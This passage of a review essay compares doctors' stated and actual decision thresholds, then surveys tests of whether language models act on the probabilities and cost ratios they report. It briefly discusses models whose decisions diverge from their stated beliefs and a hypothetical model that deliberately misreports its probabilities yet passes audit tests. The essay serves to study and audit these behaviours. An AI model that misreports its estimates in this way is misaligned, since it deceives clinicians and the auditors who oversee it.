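The match between physicians' stated weights and their decisions was 86% for embolism and 66% for leukaemia. The leukaemia vignettes described the risk of relapse without giving a number, because specialists usually discuss it that way. Some of those mismatches may therefore come from physicians who judged the risk differently from the researchers but decided in line with their own weights. The match could also be overstated, because each physician gave the weights and the decisions in one survey, and some may have adjusted one to fit the other.

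Djulbegovic and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from a second comparison, between the physicians' decisions and a threshold calculated from published data on benefits and harms. In the first vignette on each disease, the physicians were instructed to treat above that threshold. In every vignette, the number who agreed with the calculated threshold equals the number who treated, so the calculation must have favoured treatment in all six. Yet 25 of the 41 physicians declined to treat in the high-threshold embolism vignette, and 33 declined in the high-threshold leukaemia vignette. Since 29 said they knew the principles of decision analysis, the researchers conclude that physicians reject the rule itself and are not just miscalculating. The design supports that conclusion only weakly, because the first embolism vignette was, by the paper's description, the only one to combine a numerical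 rule with a numerical probability, and 40 physicians followed the rule there.

The paper also fits a model that mixes calculation with intuition, and this model matched 208 of the 246 decisions. The odds ratios for this model appear to have been swapped. The paper gives 1.75 with a 95% confidence interval of 1.67 to 4.08 for the comparison with the published-data threshold, and 2.61 with an interval of 1.11 to 2.77 for the comparison with the physicians' own weights. An odds ratio normally lies at the geometric mean of its interval's ends, which is 2.61 for the first interval and 1.75 for the second. Swapping them back makes the results consistent. The physicians' own weights predicted their decisions slightly better than the published data did, with an odds ratio of 1.49 and an interval of 1.00 to 2.23.

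### Tuberculosis

Doctors often have to decide whether to treat tuberculosis without proof of infection. A sputum smear, examined under a microscope, misses many cases, and even a culture detects no more than about 60%, according to Sreeramareddy, Rahman and colleagues' *Intuitive weights of harm for therapeutic decision making in smear-negative pulmonary Tuberculosis* (2014). They interviewed 242 mostly young physicians in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh about patients with suspected tuberculosis and a negative smear.

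The physicians estimated how often untreated tuberculosis and its treatment cause death or serious illness, and how bad the illness is compared with full health. Their median answers were that 65% of untreated patients die and another 20% suffer illness that costs them a quarter of their health. They thought treatment kills 0.7% and leaves 1.5% with side effects that cost 60% of their health. With a death counted as 1, the harm per hundred patients is roughly:

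Leaving the disease untreated: 65 + 20 × 0.25 = 70

Treating unnecessarily: 0.7 + 1.5 × 0.6 = 1.6

The researchers did this sum for each physician. The median ratio was 33, which implies a treatment threshold of 2.9%.

The same physicians also rated the two errors directly on a ten-point scale. The median rating was 9 for failing to treat a sick patient and 3 for treating a well one, and the median ratio was 3. The researchers derived the study's "intuitive threshold" of 25% from these ratings, but the physicians never stated it as a threshold.

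Moreira, Bisig and colleagues (2009), in *Weighing Harm in Therapeutic Decisions of Smear-Negative Pulmonary Tuberculosis*, had earlier asked 81 clinicians in Ecuador, Laos, Nepal and Rwanda similar questions. The median ratio was 2 when clinicians weighed the errors directly and 64 when the researchers calculated it from the clinicians' estimates. The researchers obtained a ratio of 30 when they used published probabilities. The table converts these ratios into thresholds and adds the Rwandan study from the review by de Rooij and colleagues.

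| Participants | Direct judgment | Own estimates of harm | Published data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda (28) | 52.5% | 2.8% (11.9% with cost and regret) | 2.7% |
| Ecuador, Laos, Nepal, Rwanda (81) | 33% | 1.5% | 3.2% |
| India, Pakistan, Bangladesh (242) | 25% | 2.9% (2.0% with regret) | 5.9% |

In all three studies, direct judgment gives a far higher threshold than the clinicians' own estimates of harm. Part of the gap comes from the rating scale. A physician who gives one error the lowest score, 1, and the other the highest, 10, ends up with a threshold of 9%, so a threshold of 3% would require a score above 10. Sreeramareddy and colleagues allowed such scores but acknowledge that the scale is bound to produce a ceiling effect. In India, where the median ratio was 8, the ceiling may explain much of the difference. It explains less in Pakistan and Bangladesh, where the median ratios were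 2 and 1.4 and the physicians could easily have given higher ones. In Rwanda the participants estimated a threshold directly, and the gap was still large.

False beliefs about the drugs do not explain the gap either. The South Asian physicians overestimated deaths from treatment about eightfold (0.7% against 0.09% in the literature), but they underestimated serious non-fatal side effects (1.5% against 5.8%). Their estimates of harm therefore led to a lower threshold than the published data did. Moreira and colleagues conclude that clinicians know the probabilities but fail to incorporate them into their decisions, and they found no link between a clinician's experience and the accuracy of the weights. This conclusion overstates what the clinicians knew, since Sreeramareddy and colleagues report that those in Moreira's study overestimated treatment deaths tenfold. However, a clinician's direct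 judgment can agree with her beliefs even if those beliefs are inaccurate.

Some clinicians may want a high threshold because they overestimate how many more patients they would treat with a lower one. *Why Are Clinicians Reluctant to Apply Threshold Theory?* (Van den Ende, Moreira and Bisoffi, 2010) reports that doctors in training sessions feared that halving the threshold would double the number of patients they treated. The doctors seemed to imagine patients spread evenly across all probabilities of disease. Even with that spread, lowering the threshold from 50% to 25% would raise the share treated from half to three quarters. The rise would be smaller if good tests had already moved most patients close to 0% or 100%.

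These interviews show that clinicians' statements about tuberculosis conflict with one another, but they recorded no treatment decisions, so they can't show which statement, if any, matches what the clinicians do. Vignettes can help. De Rooij and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Boyles and others that gave clinicians cases of possible tuberculosis in patients with HIV and randomly varied the stated probability. For possible tuberculosis outside the brain, the operative threshold was 3.4% for unstable hospital patients and 79.6% for stable ones. For unstable patients with possible tuberculous meningitis, it was close to zero. A clinician who reported a single threshold for "tuberculosis", whether 3% or 50%, would misdescribe her decisions for many of these patients.

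### When the calculated threshold is at fault

A clinician's decisions may differ from a calculated threshold because the formula is wrong. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, a 2023 paper, raises the question of whether thresholds calculated from harms and thresholds derived from practice estimate the same thing.

For tuberculosis, de Rooij and colleagues argue that the usual calculation counts death and illness but leaves out other harms. Treating many people without the disease would strain a poor country's health system. A patient with a 5% probability of tuberculosis also probably has some other illness, and starting tuberculosis drugs may delay the right treatment. Including these harms would raise H, the harm of treating a well patient, and with it the threshold. But H would have to be 11 times as big to move the South Asian threshold from 2.9% to 25%.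 The Rwandan calculation already includes cost and regret, and H would still have to increase eightfold to move its result from 11.9% to 52.5%. Harms that large may be possible in an overstretched clinic, but nobody in these studies measured them.

Regret alone is a poor explanation. The South Asian physicians weighted a death caused by withholding treatment 4 times as heavily as a natural death, and one caused by unjustified treatment 3 times as heavily. Including these weights lowered their threshold from 2.9% to 2.0%, whereas including cost and regret raised the Rwandan threshold.

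The calculation also counts all the harm of untreated tuberculosis instead of only the part that treatment would prevent. Treatment succeeded in about 90% of new cases in the three South Asian countries, so correcting this error would raise the threshold only from 2.9% to about 3.3%.

Double counting, which produced the 83% threshold in the rivaroxaban example, is a more serious problem for the 2014 vignettes. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic and colleagues give one formula for the probability of disease and another for the risk of the event without treatment:

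Disease threshold = v × harm of treatment / (relative risk reduction × M)

Event threshold = v × harm of treatment / relative risk reduction

Here M is the risk of the event in untreated patients with the disease, and v is how bad the patient considers the treatment's harm relative to the event. Multiplying the first threshold by M gives the second. A 10% risk of another clot is well above the correct threshold of 5.9%, so a doctor who continues rivaroxaban at that risk is following her threshold. A researcher who compared the risk with 83% instead would wrongly conclude that she had ignored it.

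An auditor who counts different outcomes can accuse doctors of the opposite error. One of the 602 patients on rivaroxaban died from a clot and none died from bleeding. If only deaths count, the threshold is 0%, and any doctor who stops the drug is wrong. Most patients consider a bleed about three quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the event threshold to 4.4%. A doctor who treats at a 5% risk of another clot may appear to break the rule when she is only following her patient's values.

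*The threshold model revisited* lists pulmonary embolism and cancer relapse, the two conditions in the 2014 vignettes, among those open to double counting. If the published benefits in that study were emboli or relapses prevented, its calculated thresholds could be wrong, and the physicians who "rejected" the rule may have been right. This criticism applies less to tuberculosis, because the diagnosis refers to an infection and the harms are death and illness. Djulbegovic and colleagues accept the original formula in such cases. Their correction also lowers thresholds, so it could not explain why clinicians' thresholds for tuberculosis seem too high.

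*The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* (Mungan, 2026) identifies a different error in decisions about testing. The standard formulas for the testing and test-treatment thresholds assume that a test has one sensitivity and one specificity, as if every result were either positive or negative. But many tests return a number, and the best cutoff for that number depends on how likely the disease was before the test. Ignoring this can make the testing threshold too high, the test-treatment threshold too low, or both, so testing seems worthwhile over too narrow a range of disease probabilities.

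The effect can be large. The hypothetical test from the first section had 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and testing was worthwhile when the probability of disease was between about 1.6% and 45%. Suppose the same test returns a number. For a patient who probably does not have the disease, the doctor can require a very high reading before treating, which might give 60% sensitivity and 99% specificity. The testing threshold then falls to 0.06 / 6.01, or 1.0%. For a patient who probably has the disease, she can treat unless the reading is very low. With 99% sensitivity and 60% specificity, the test-treatment threshold rises to 0.55 / 0.7, or 79%. A doctor who orders the test at 60% would seem to break the rule if the auditor used the simpler formula.

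Mungan's argument applies only to decisions in which a test is available, so it does not affect the embolism and leukaemia vignettes, where the physicians could not test, or the treatment thresholds calculated for tuberculosis. The objections about omitted harms and double counting do not affect one result from the 2014 study, the comparison of decisions with the physicians' own weights. The physicians could include any harm they liked in those weights, so the ten who acted against them in the high-threshold embolism vignette departed from their own rule.

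### What general practitioners said they considered

A researcher can avoid calculating a threshold by asking doctors which facts influence them and checking whether those facts affect their decisions. Evans, Harries and colleagues (1995), in *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*, did this with 35 general practitioners around Plymouth in England. Each doctor saw 130 imaginary patients with raised cholesterol and marked how likely they were to prescribe a lipid-lowering drug, from 0 to 100%. The researchers varied 13 facts, or cues, such as cholesterol level, smoking and family history, almost independently so that they could separate the effects.

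For each doctor, a linear regression estimated the weight of every cue from −1 to 1, where 0 means no influence. Right after making their decisions, the doctors rated from 0 to 10 how much each cue had affected those decisions. The table shows six of the cues that most doctors said made them more likely to prescribe. A cue counts as having a detectable effect if its weight was positive and statistically significant.

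| Cue | Said it favoured prescribing (of 34) | Detectable effect (of 33) | Median stated weight (0 to 10) | Mean regression weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol level | 34 | 31 | 9 | 0.38 |
| Diabetes | 28 | 20 | 7 | 0.15 |
| Patient's attitude to treatment | 27 | 16 | 6 | 0.17 |
| Evidence of arteriosclerosis | 28 | 6 | 6 | 0.09 |
| Hypertension | 27 | 7 | 6 | 0.06 |
| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 7 | 7 | 0.06 |

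Almost all the doctors said that family history mattered, but it had a detectable effect on the decisions of only seven. Doctors were usually right when they said they had ignored a cue, but their reports of using one were unreliable. Evans and colleagues suggest that doctors know these risk factors are relevant but cannot combine so many of them by intuition.

The counts overstate the failure somewhat. With 130 cases and 13 cues, a weight would need to be about 0.13 to 0.18 to reach significance if the regression explained up to half the variation in a doctor's ratings. A doctor who really gave family history a weight of 0.1 could easily fall short of significance. Averaging the weights avoids this problem. The doctors rated cholesterol only slightly above family history, 9 against 7, but cholesterol's average effect on their decisions was about six times as large. They gave diabetes and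 family history the same median rating of 7, although diabetes had more than twice the effect.

Smoking raises the risk of heart disease, so a doctor who treated according to risk would be more likely to prescribe to a smoker, or at least no less likely. Eleven doctors were significantly less likely to prescribe to smokers and three were more likely. Nineteen openly said that smoking counted against treatment. Some considered the drug a waste of money for a patient who continued to smoke, and others would withhold it until the patient changed. Doctors who prescribed less to smokers also tended to prescribe less to overweight patients. If such a doctor reported a single risk threshold, it would misstate how she treats these patients, even if she could explain the exception.

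Most of the doctors said they had no protocol for treating raised cholesterol or did not follow the one they had. Written guidance would therefore have revealed little about the thresholds they acted on, and their own account of the cues they used would have been unreliable in a different way.

### Better probabilities, the same prescriptions

A doctor who treats above a fixed threshold should treat fewer patients if she learns that she has been overestimating the probability of disease. *You Can Lead a Horse to Water* (Poses, Cebul and Wigton, 1995) reports data from real patients that can test this. Doctors at a university health service in Pennsylvania had been overestimating the probability that students with sore throats had a streptococcal infection, which antibiotics can treat. Training in probability markedly reduced the overestimates, but the share of patients given antibiotics did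 not fall. It was 34.5% (100 of 290) before the training and 40% (90 of 225) afterwards. At a comparison site in Nebraska, a standard lecture made no major difference to the estimates or the treatment.

The increase in prescribing could be due to chance. Treating the patients as independent gives a 95% confidence interval that runs from a fall of about 3 percentage points to a rise of about 14, so a large fall is unlikely. Doctors prescribed antibiotics to only a third of patients at the start, so any threshold probably lay well inside the range of their estimates, and a general drop in those estimates should have moved some patients below it. But Poses and colleagues did this analysis after the trial, and the patients seen before the training were different from those seen after it. If the estimates fell mainly for patients far above or below the threshold, prescribing would not have changed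 even among doctors who followed their thresholds exactly.

The doctors may instead have been responding to the patient's symptoms without using the probability at all. Suppose a doctor always prescribes for a certain combination of fever and swollen glands. Before the training she estimates the chance of infection in these patients at 60%, and afterwards at 30%. An auditor who fitted a curve to her decisions and probabilities would report that her operative threshold had fallen by about half, although she was treating the same patients. Poses and colleagues did find that the relationship between clinical signs and treatment hardly changed.

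However, several surveys cited in a 2007 study protocol, *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use*, suggest that physicians choose drugs based on how likely they think the relevant outcomes are. But a physician may weigh the chance that a drug will help without using the probability of disease that a researcher asks for. Surveys can also show that decisions and estimates go together without following what happens when the estimates change, as the sore-throat study did.

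### How strong the evidence is

The tuberculosis result is the most consistent in direction. In each of the three South Asian countries, the median ratio calculated from the physicians' own estimates was 8 to 15 times the ratio from their direct ratings. In the four-country study, the difference was 32-fold. The scale's ceiling and the omitted harms make the true size of the gap uncertain, and all these figures come from interviews.

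There is much less direct evidence on whether doctors act on their own stated rule. It comes mainly from the 41 physicians who were given six vignettes and the 33 general practitioners whose ratings Evans and colleagues could analyse. Later work has often measured only the decisions. Boland and Lehmann, for example, compared the glaucoma specialists' decisions with a threshold suggested by experts rather than one the specialists had stated. De Rooij and colleagues warn that physicians may answer vignettes as they think they should. Even in a larger study, this could make their decisions look closer to their stated rules than they are in a busy clinic.

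Records of real care avoid that bias but usually lack the physician's own threshold. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) used an algorithm to predict the results of emergency department tests for heart attacks and compared the predictions with physicians' decisions to test. They calculate that 49% of the tests were not worth doing if a year of life is worth $150,000. The physicians who ordered those tests may have overestimated the risk, or they may have been following a very low testing threshold that they would have openly defended. We can't tell which from the records, because nobody asked the physicians for a probability or a threshold.

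## Testing whether a model's stated probability drives its decision

A language model may respond to a patient's symptoms without using the probability it states, as the doctors in the sore-throat study may have done. Suppose a model advises treatment whenever a vignette mentions both fever and low blood pressure, and produces a probability only because the auditor asks for one. Sicker patients will tend to get both higher probabilities and more treatment, so the regression will produce an operative threshold even though the model never uses one. An auditor should therefore check whether the stated probability affects the decision before comparing the fitted threshold with a reported or instructed one.

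*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) derives two tests of whether a model's stated probability drives its decision. For each patient, the auditor needs the model's stated probability, its decision and the true diagnosis, but does not need to know how the model weighs a missed case against a false alarm.

### Sufficiency and monotonicity

The sufficiency test looks at patients to whom the model gives the same probability, say 30%. If that 30% contains everything about the chance of disease that the decision uses, then whatever leads the model to treat some of these patients and not others has nothing to do with who is sick. Disease should be equally common among the treated and the untreated. If the treated patients are sick more often, the decision used information that the stated probability left out. With p for the stated probability and a for the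 action, the condition is:

Pr(disease | p, a) = Pr(disease | p), for every action a

The monotonicity test compares the model's choices across patients with different stated probabilities of disease. As the probability rises, the choices should shift towards the action that suits a sick patient. If the only options are to treat or not, the share of patients treated should never fall.

The table shows two invented systems, each with 100 patients at every probability. Both are perfectly calibrated.

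| System | Stated probability | Treated (of 100) | Sick among the treated | Sick among the untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10 | 50% | 6% |
| A | 30% | 40 | 60% | 10% |
| A | 60% | 80 | 70% | 20% |
| B | 10% | 20 | 10% | 10% |
| B | 30% | 80 | 30% | 30% |
| B | 60% | 40 | 60% | 60% |

System A passes the monotonicity test but fails the sufficiency test. A curve fitted to its decisions gives an operative threshold of about 36%, but the system may be applying a sharp threshold to a better estimate that it never states. A clinician who reads "30%, do not treat" will think the patient's risk is 30%, when only 10% of patients with that output are sick.

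System B fails monotonicity but passes sufficiency because its probabilities are so accurate. If the stated probability equals the true frequency of disease among patients with the same vignette, nothing else in the vignette can improve the prediction, so even a system that decided by tossing a coin would pass. When a model's probabilities are crude, its decisions can add more information about who has the disease, so a large sufficiency failure may partly reflect poor probabilities.

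Monotonicity needs a more general form when the model can also defer, because deferrals should become more common and then less common as the probability rises. Each action gets a score, d(a), for how much better it is when the patient is sick than when the patient is well. With q(a) as the share of patients at probability p who receive action a, the average score

m(p) = Σ q(a) × d(a)

must not fall as p rises. Nobody knows the model's scores, so software searches for the set, on a scale from 0 to 1, that makes the smallest step in m as large as possible. That smallest step is the margin. It is 0.30 for System A, whose treatment rate rises by 30 and then 40 percentage points, and −0.40 for System B. A negative margin means that no scores can make the choices monotone. Because the software is free to choose the scores, a model that treated fewer patients the higher its stated probability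 would also pass. An auditor who knows what "treat" means should fix the order of the actions herself.

Both conditions follow from a loose definition of rational choice. Yamin and colleagues assume that an agent sets its chances of taking each action, q, so as to maximise

Σ q(a) × [p × u(a, disease) + (1 − p) × u(a, no disease)] − C(q)

Here u is the utility of an action for a sick or a well patient, and C is a convex function that allows for lapses and habits. One choice of C gives the discrete-choice model that recovers cost ratios from decisions. The formula uses no information about the patient except p, so once p is known, the action cannot add information about the diagnosis. Mild irrationality therefore cannot explain why a model fails either test, because no agent of this kind could believe the stated probabilities and behave as the model does.

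However, the definition lets utilities depend on nothing about the patient except whether they have the disease, while good clinicians also consider other characteristics. A doctor may want a higher probability of embolism before giving anticoagulants to a frail patient, for whom a bleed would be worse. She could fail the sufficiency test if, at a given stated probability, frail patients had an embolism more or less often than other patients. Yamin and colleagues need the restriction because any behaviour would count as rational without it. An auditor can limit the problem by choosing cases in which treatment would be about equally harmful for everyone.

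### Results on four diagnostic tasks

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at its minimal and high reasoning settings, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks. In two of them, the models judged whether patients had structural heart disease, based on heart tracings and demographic details, and whether respondents to a US health survey had diabetes or prediabetes. The other two concerned fever in children and colic in crying infants, and used cases drawn from probability networks that a paediatric expert had built. Each model saw 200 cases per task, each case five times, and gave its probabilities and decisions in separate conversations. For the decision, it said whether it could make a diagnosis and what it would diagnose if it had to. The researchers turned these answers into three actions: diagnose disease, diagnose no disease or defer.

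They first estimated conditional mutual information, which is zero when the action adds no information about the diagnosis beyond the stated probability. Its 95% confidence interval was above zero for all 16 pairs of model and task, so every pair failed strict sufficiency. To measure how much the action added, they trained a statistical model to predict the diagnosis from the stated probability alone, and then from the probability and the action together. In the invented example, knowing the action would cut the squared prediction error by about 22% for System A and not at all for System B.

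| Model | Average cut in prediction error | 95% interval | Tasks strictly monotone (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2% to 13.5% | 2 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% | 2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | −4.8% to 15.1% | 3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% | 2 |

The results differed greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. Knowing the action cut the prediction error by 30% for Llama on diabetes and by 22% for DeepSeek on heart disease, but it made the predictions slightly worse for DeepSeek on crying infants. Only 8 of the 16 pairs had an interval entirely above zero on this measure. The information measure may indicate failures where there are none. Each patient appears five times with the same diagnosis, and the paper describes keeping a patient's repetitions together only for the prediction comparison. If the information measure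 treated the repetitions as independent, an action that only helped identify the patient could appear informative about the disease. The evidence of a substantial failure is strong for heart disease and for Llama on most tasks. For GPT-5 on fever and diabetes, any failure was slight. Newer models may do better still, since Smolin and Wilder, whose tests included GPT-5.6, found that the remaining dependence was typically small for capable models.

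To test monotonicity, the researchers sorted the stated probabilities into five groups. Nine of the 16 pairs were strictly monotone, and six more were consistent with choices that never moved the wrong way but sometimes barely moved. Llama violated monotonicity on fever, with a margin of −0.011. Even under the most favourable scores, its choices moved the wrong way by about one percentage point at some step, which is too little to matter to a clinician. Llama on crying infants is a real counterpart of System A, because it had the largest margin of any pair, 0.27, yet its actions still cut the prediction error by 11%.

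To test whether bad calibration explained the failures, Yamin and colleagues corrected the stated probabilities with isotonic regression, which replaces them with observed frequencies while keeping them in the same order. All 16 pairs still failed, and the measured dependence rose in 15 of them. For GPT-5 at high reasoning on heart disease, it rose from 0.075 to 0.330.

Recalibration changes the probability assigned to a group of patients but not who is in the group. Suppose a model states 20% for a hundred patients, of whom 30 are sick. It treats 40 of them, including 24 of the sick. Correcting the 20% to 30% makes the probability accurate on average, but the proportion who are sick remains 60% among treated patients and 10% among untreated ones. Isotonic regression can make the failure worse because it often gives the same corrected value to patients whose original probabilities were different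 but close. The decision then carries more information about who is sick that the probability lacks. Conversely, a model whose probabilities are all too high can pass the sufficiency test if its decisions depend on those same inflated probabilities.

### How the way of asking changes the number

A model may fail the test because the auditor asked for the probability in the wrong way. The simplest method is to ask the model to state a number. Another is to ask a yes-or-no question and compare the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as the next token, or piece of text. Researchers can also ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree.

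Methods for eliciting a model's probabilities can fail badly. In *Position Paper On Diagnostic Uncertainty Estimation from Large Language Models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2024) gave two older models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B, the records of 660 hospital patients and asked about sepsis, arrhythmia and heart failure. Every token probability fell between 32.3% and 33.7%. An auditor who relied on these numbers would conclude that the models should treat everyone at a treatment threshold of 9% and nobody at 40%. Neither the token probabilities nor the percentages the models stated in words ranked sick patients above well ones better than chance.

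A model's stated confidence and the confidence calculated from its token probabilities can measure different things, even when both are useful. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 general-knowledge questions and found that the two measures correlated at only 0.3 to 0.4. When the models could decline to answer, each measure helped predict whether they declined, even when the researchers controlled for the other, so neither fully captured what the decision used. In one of the models, Gemma 3 27B, the researchers could partly predict both measures from the network's internal activity just before it answered. They conclude that both are incomplete readings of a richer internal state.

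The same study offers evidence that some form of confidence does drive decisions. Kumaran and colleagues shifted Gemma's internal activity along a direction that separated high-confidence answers from low-confidence ones. Gemma declined 66.5% of questions under the largest shift they tried toward low confidence, and 7.0% under a shift toward high confidence. But they had defined that direction by comparing Gemma's confidence in its best answer with its confidence in the option to decline, so part of the effect may come from changing its inclination to decline rather than its confidence in its answer.

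Noise in the model's probability estimates may explain the failures in the diagnostic tasks more simply than a hidden belief does. When Yamin and colleagues repeated a question, the stated probability typically varied by about 10 percentage points. A model that states 30% in one conversation may estimate 50% in the separate conversation where it makes the decision, and advise treatment for that reason. The decision then reflects a second estimate of the same patient's risk, and two noisy estimates predict the diagnosis better than one. The model therefore fails the sufficiency test even though it acted on an honest estimate. An auditor can check for this by averaging several stated probabilities for each patient and running the test again. If the decision now adds much less to the prediction, noise was probably the main cause.

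Asking for the probability and the decision in one conversation would remove much of this noise, because both answers would share the same initial reasoning. In Smolin and Wilder's tests, differences in that reasoning accounted for about half the variation in a model's probabilities for a single case. But a model that has just written "30%" may adjust its decision to fit, and agreement between the two would then be weak evidence of how it decides when nobody asks for a probability. Kumaran and colleagues had a related problem when they told the models to decline to answer below a given level of confidence. GPT-4o's token-based confidence under that instruction already reflected its decision, so they used its confidence from an earlier run in which it could not decline.

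Prompt wording also affects the probabilities that at least some models state. Yamin and colleagues told the models that their probabilities would be scored by squared error, which should not change an honest answer. GPT-5 at high reasoning typically changed its probability by 7 percentage points, no more than its ordinary variation between repetitions. Llama typically changed its probability by 22 points, compared with an ordinary variation of 10.

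Checking whether a model's probabilities obey the rules of probability cannot replace the decision tests. One such rule is that a patient's risk of diabetes should equal the average of the risks with and without high blood pressure, weighted by how likely the patient is to have high blood pressure. The models typically broke this kind of rule by much more than a statistical baseline did, and those that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this check.

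### Confidence and action in interactive settings

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested whether models act on their confidence when they bet, search for information and respond to a challenge. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave probabilities for 366 forecasting questions and separately bet on them at market odds. A model that gives an event a 60% probability should bet on it when the market odds imply 45%. Each model bet on the side its own probability favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet against that side more than half the time. Nearly all the models had bet sensibly on a fair coin, so the task itself was not too hard for them.

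Seeing the market odds does not easily explain the result either, because a model that moved its estimate partway towards the odds would bet less but still on the same side. However, the models could reason before they bet, whereas the token-based probabilities for these questions came from a single-letter answer. Some of the contradictory bets may therefore reflect a better estimate that the model reached while reasoning.

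In the other tests, a model could look up an answer with a search tool, or a user told it that its answer was wrong. A consistent model should search more often, and change its answer more readily, when its confidence is low. Pal and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, where 1 means perfect consistency. This is a version of the monotonicity test, so a high score would not show that the stated confidence is sufficient. Most models were only moderately consistent in searching when unsure, and some combinations of model and method showed almost no relationship between confidence and searching. When users challenged their answers, GPT-4o scored 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44.

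Better calibration correlated only weakly with consistency, at 0.17 on average. Seven models are too few to show that the two are unrelated, but the result gives an auditor no reason to accept a good calibration score in place of a test of behaviour.

Pal and colleagues also report an average consistency of 0.61 for repeated sampling, 0.47 for token probabilities and 0.36 for confidence stated in words. These averages are hard to compare because they come from different tests. The sampling average comes only from three open models that faced a user's challenge. Token probabilities average 0.41 for the same models and test, so sampling is more consistent there. The average for confidence in words comes from betting and searching, so we cannot tell from it whether asking in words is worse than sampling.

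A model's stated confidence can help an outside observer even if the model makes little use of it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, let ten models decline questions and warned them of penalties for wrong answers. The models almost always answered, even when the penalties made declining the better choice for most of the hard questions. All ten would have scored better on the hardest set of questions if ordinary software had decided when to decline by applying the best rule to their stated confidence.

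Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, examined an agent, a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal. The model gpt-oss-20b moved through a small text grid, where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The researchers recorded 200 runs with 3,194 moves. They trained classifiers to decode the model's belief about its situation from its internal activity, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. Their belief-action gap is:

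Gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the move made

Both expectations use the decoded belief, so the gap is zero when the agent makes the best move given what it appears to believe. The average gap fell from 0.467 before the model reasoned to 0.268 afterwards, although the decoded belief became less precise. Okcu and colleagues infer that reasoning can align actions with beliefs without making the beliefs more precise. But the inferred values predicted only 29% of moves before reasoning and 45% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing among the four directions. Some of the drop in the gap may therefore come from a better estimate of what the model valued.

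The study's evidence from the model's own reports does not depend on those inferred values. In the cases with reports, the model's preferred move changed 682 times during reasoning, but only 14 of those changes coincided with a change in whether any of its reports about the grid was correct. In three illustrative cases, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and moved that way anyway. Its preferred move typically settled about halfway through its reasoning. If clinical models behave the same way, a probability that a model states at the end of its reasoning may come well after its decision.

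### What a pass leaves open

Yamin and colleagues prove that their two tests capture everything an auditor can check from stated probabilities, decisions and diagnoses without assuming anything about the model's utilities. If a model passes both, some near-rational agent that sincerely held those probabilities would produce exactly the same data. They describe a pass as closer to failing to falsify the model's report than to proving it. A pass applies only to the kinds of cases tested and does not rule out deliberate misreporting.

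For example, suppose a model always states half the odds it really acts on. Patients with the same real estimate also have the same stated one, so the model passes the sufficiency test. A higher stated probability always means a higher real one, so it can pass the monotricity test too. Yet every probability it states is false, so the auditor will recover the wrong threshold. Comparing the stated probabilities with outcomes might show that they are too low, but not whether the model is misreporting a good estimate or accurately reporting a bad one.

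The model that treats everyone with fever and low blood pressure could also pass both tests, if its stated probabilities were accurate and patients with those signs were sicker. To detect it, an auditor has to change the probability while keeping the signs the same. She could add a line to the vignette saying the disease is rare in the patient's region, then see whether the decisions change with the stated probabilities.

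## Whether language models act on the cost ratios they report

An auditor who has a model's stated probabilities still needs to know how the model weighs a missed case against a false alarm. The easiest way to find out is to ask, and language models readily answer with numbers. In their study of revealed preferences, Yamin and colleagues asked models for these numbers and checked whether the models' diagnoses agreed with them. This study is the most direct evidence on whether a clinical model acts on the threshold it reports. It used the same models and tasks as the sufficiency and monotonicity tests: GPT-5 at minimal and high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, on heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant colic.

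### How the study collected reports and decisions

Yamin and colleagues asked for the costs in two ways. In one prompt, which described no patient, they told the model it was helping to design a decision support system, defined a false positive, a false negative and a deferral, and asked how costly each should be. In the other, they described a particular patient and asked for the costs in that case, since a model might describe its priorities more accurately when given a specific patient.

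The model made its decisions in separate conversations that did not mention costs. As in the tests of stated probabilities, it said whether it could decide and gave a yes or no either way, and the researchers counted a deferral whenever it said it could not decide.

For each model and task, they used the discrete-choice method to find the costs that best explained the model's decisions. They then used each set of costs, reported or fitted, with the model's stated probabilities to find the action with the lowest expected cost for each patient, and counted how often the model had chosen it.

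### How well the decisions matched

All the models tended to overstate the cost of a missed case relative to a false alarm, compared with the ratio that fitted their decisions. Both versions of GPT-5 also overstated the cost of deferring. A higher ratio means a lower threshold for diagnosing disease, so the models tended to diagnose less readily than their reported ratios implied. For example, a model that reported a ratio of 8 but acted on a ratio of 2 would have a reported threshold of 11% and an operative threshold of 33%. These numbers are illustrative, because Yamin and colleagues plot the ratios without listing the values.

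The table shows how often the decisions matched each rule, averaged over the tasks. The last two columns leave out diabetes.

| Model | Reported for the task | Reported for each patient | Fitted | Reported for the task, no diabetes | Fitted, no diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% | 32.3% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% | 64.0% | 72.8% |
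| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% | 59.0% | 56.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% | 43.7% | 66.4% |

GPT-5 at minimal reasoning has by far the largest gap. Its reported costs match less than a third of its decisions, which is worse than picking one of the three actions at random. At high reasoning the gap is much smaller. On heart disease it is only 2.8 percentage points, with the reported costs matching 81.5% of decisions and the fitted costs matching 84.3%.

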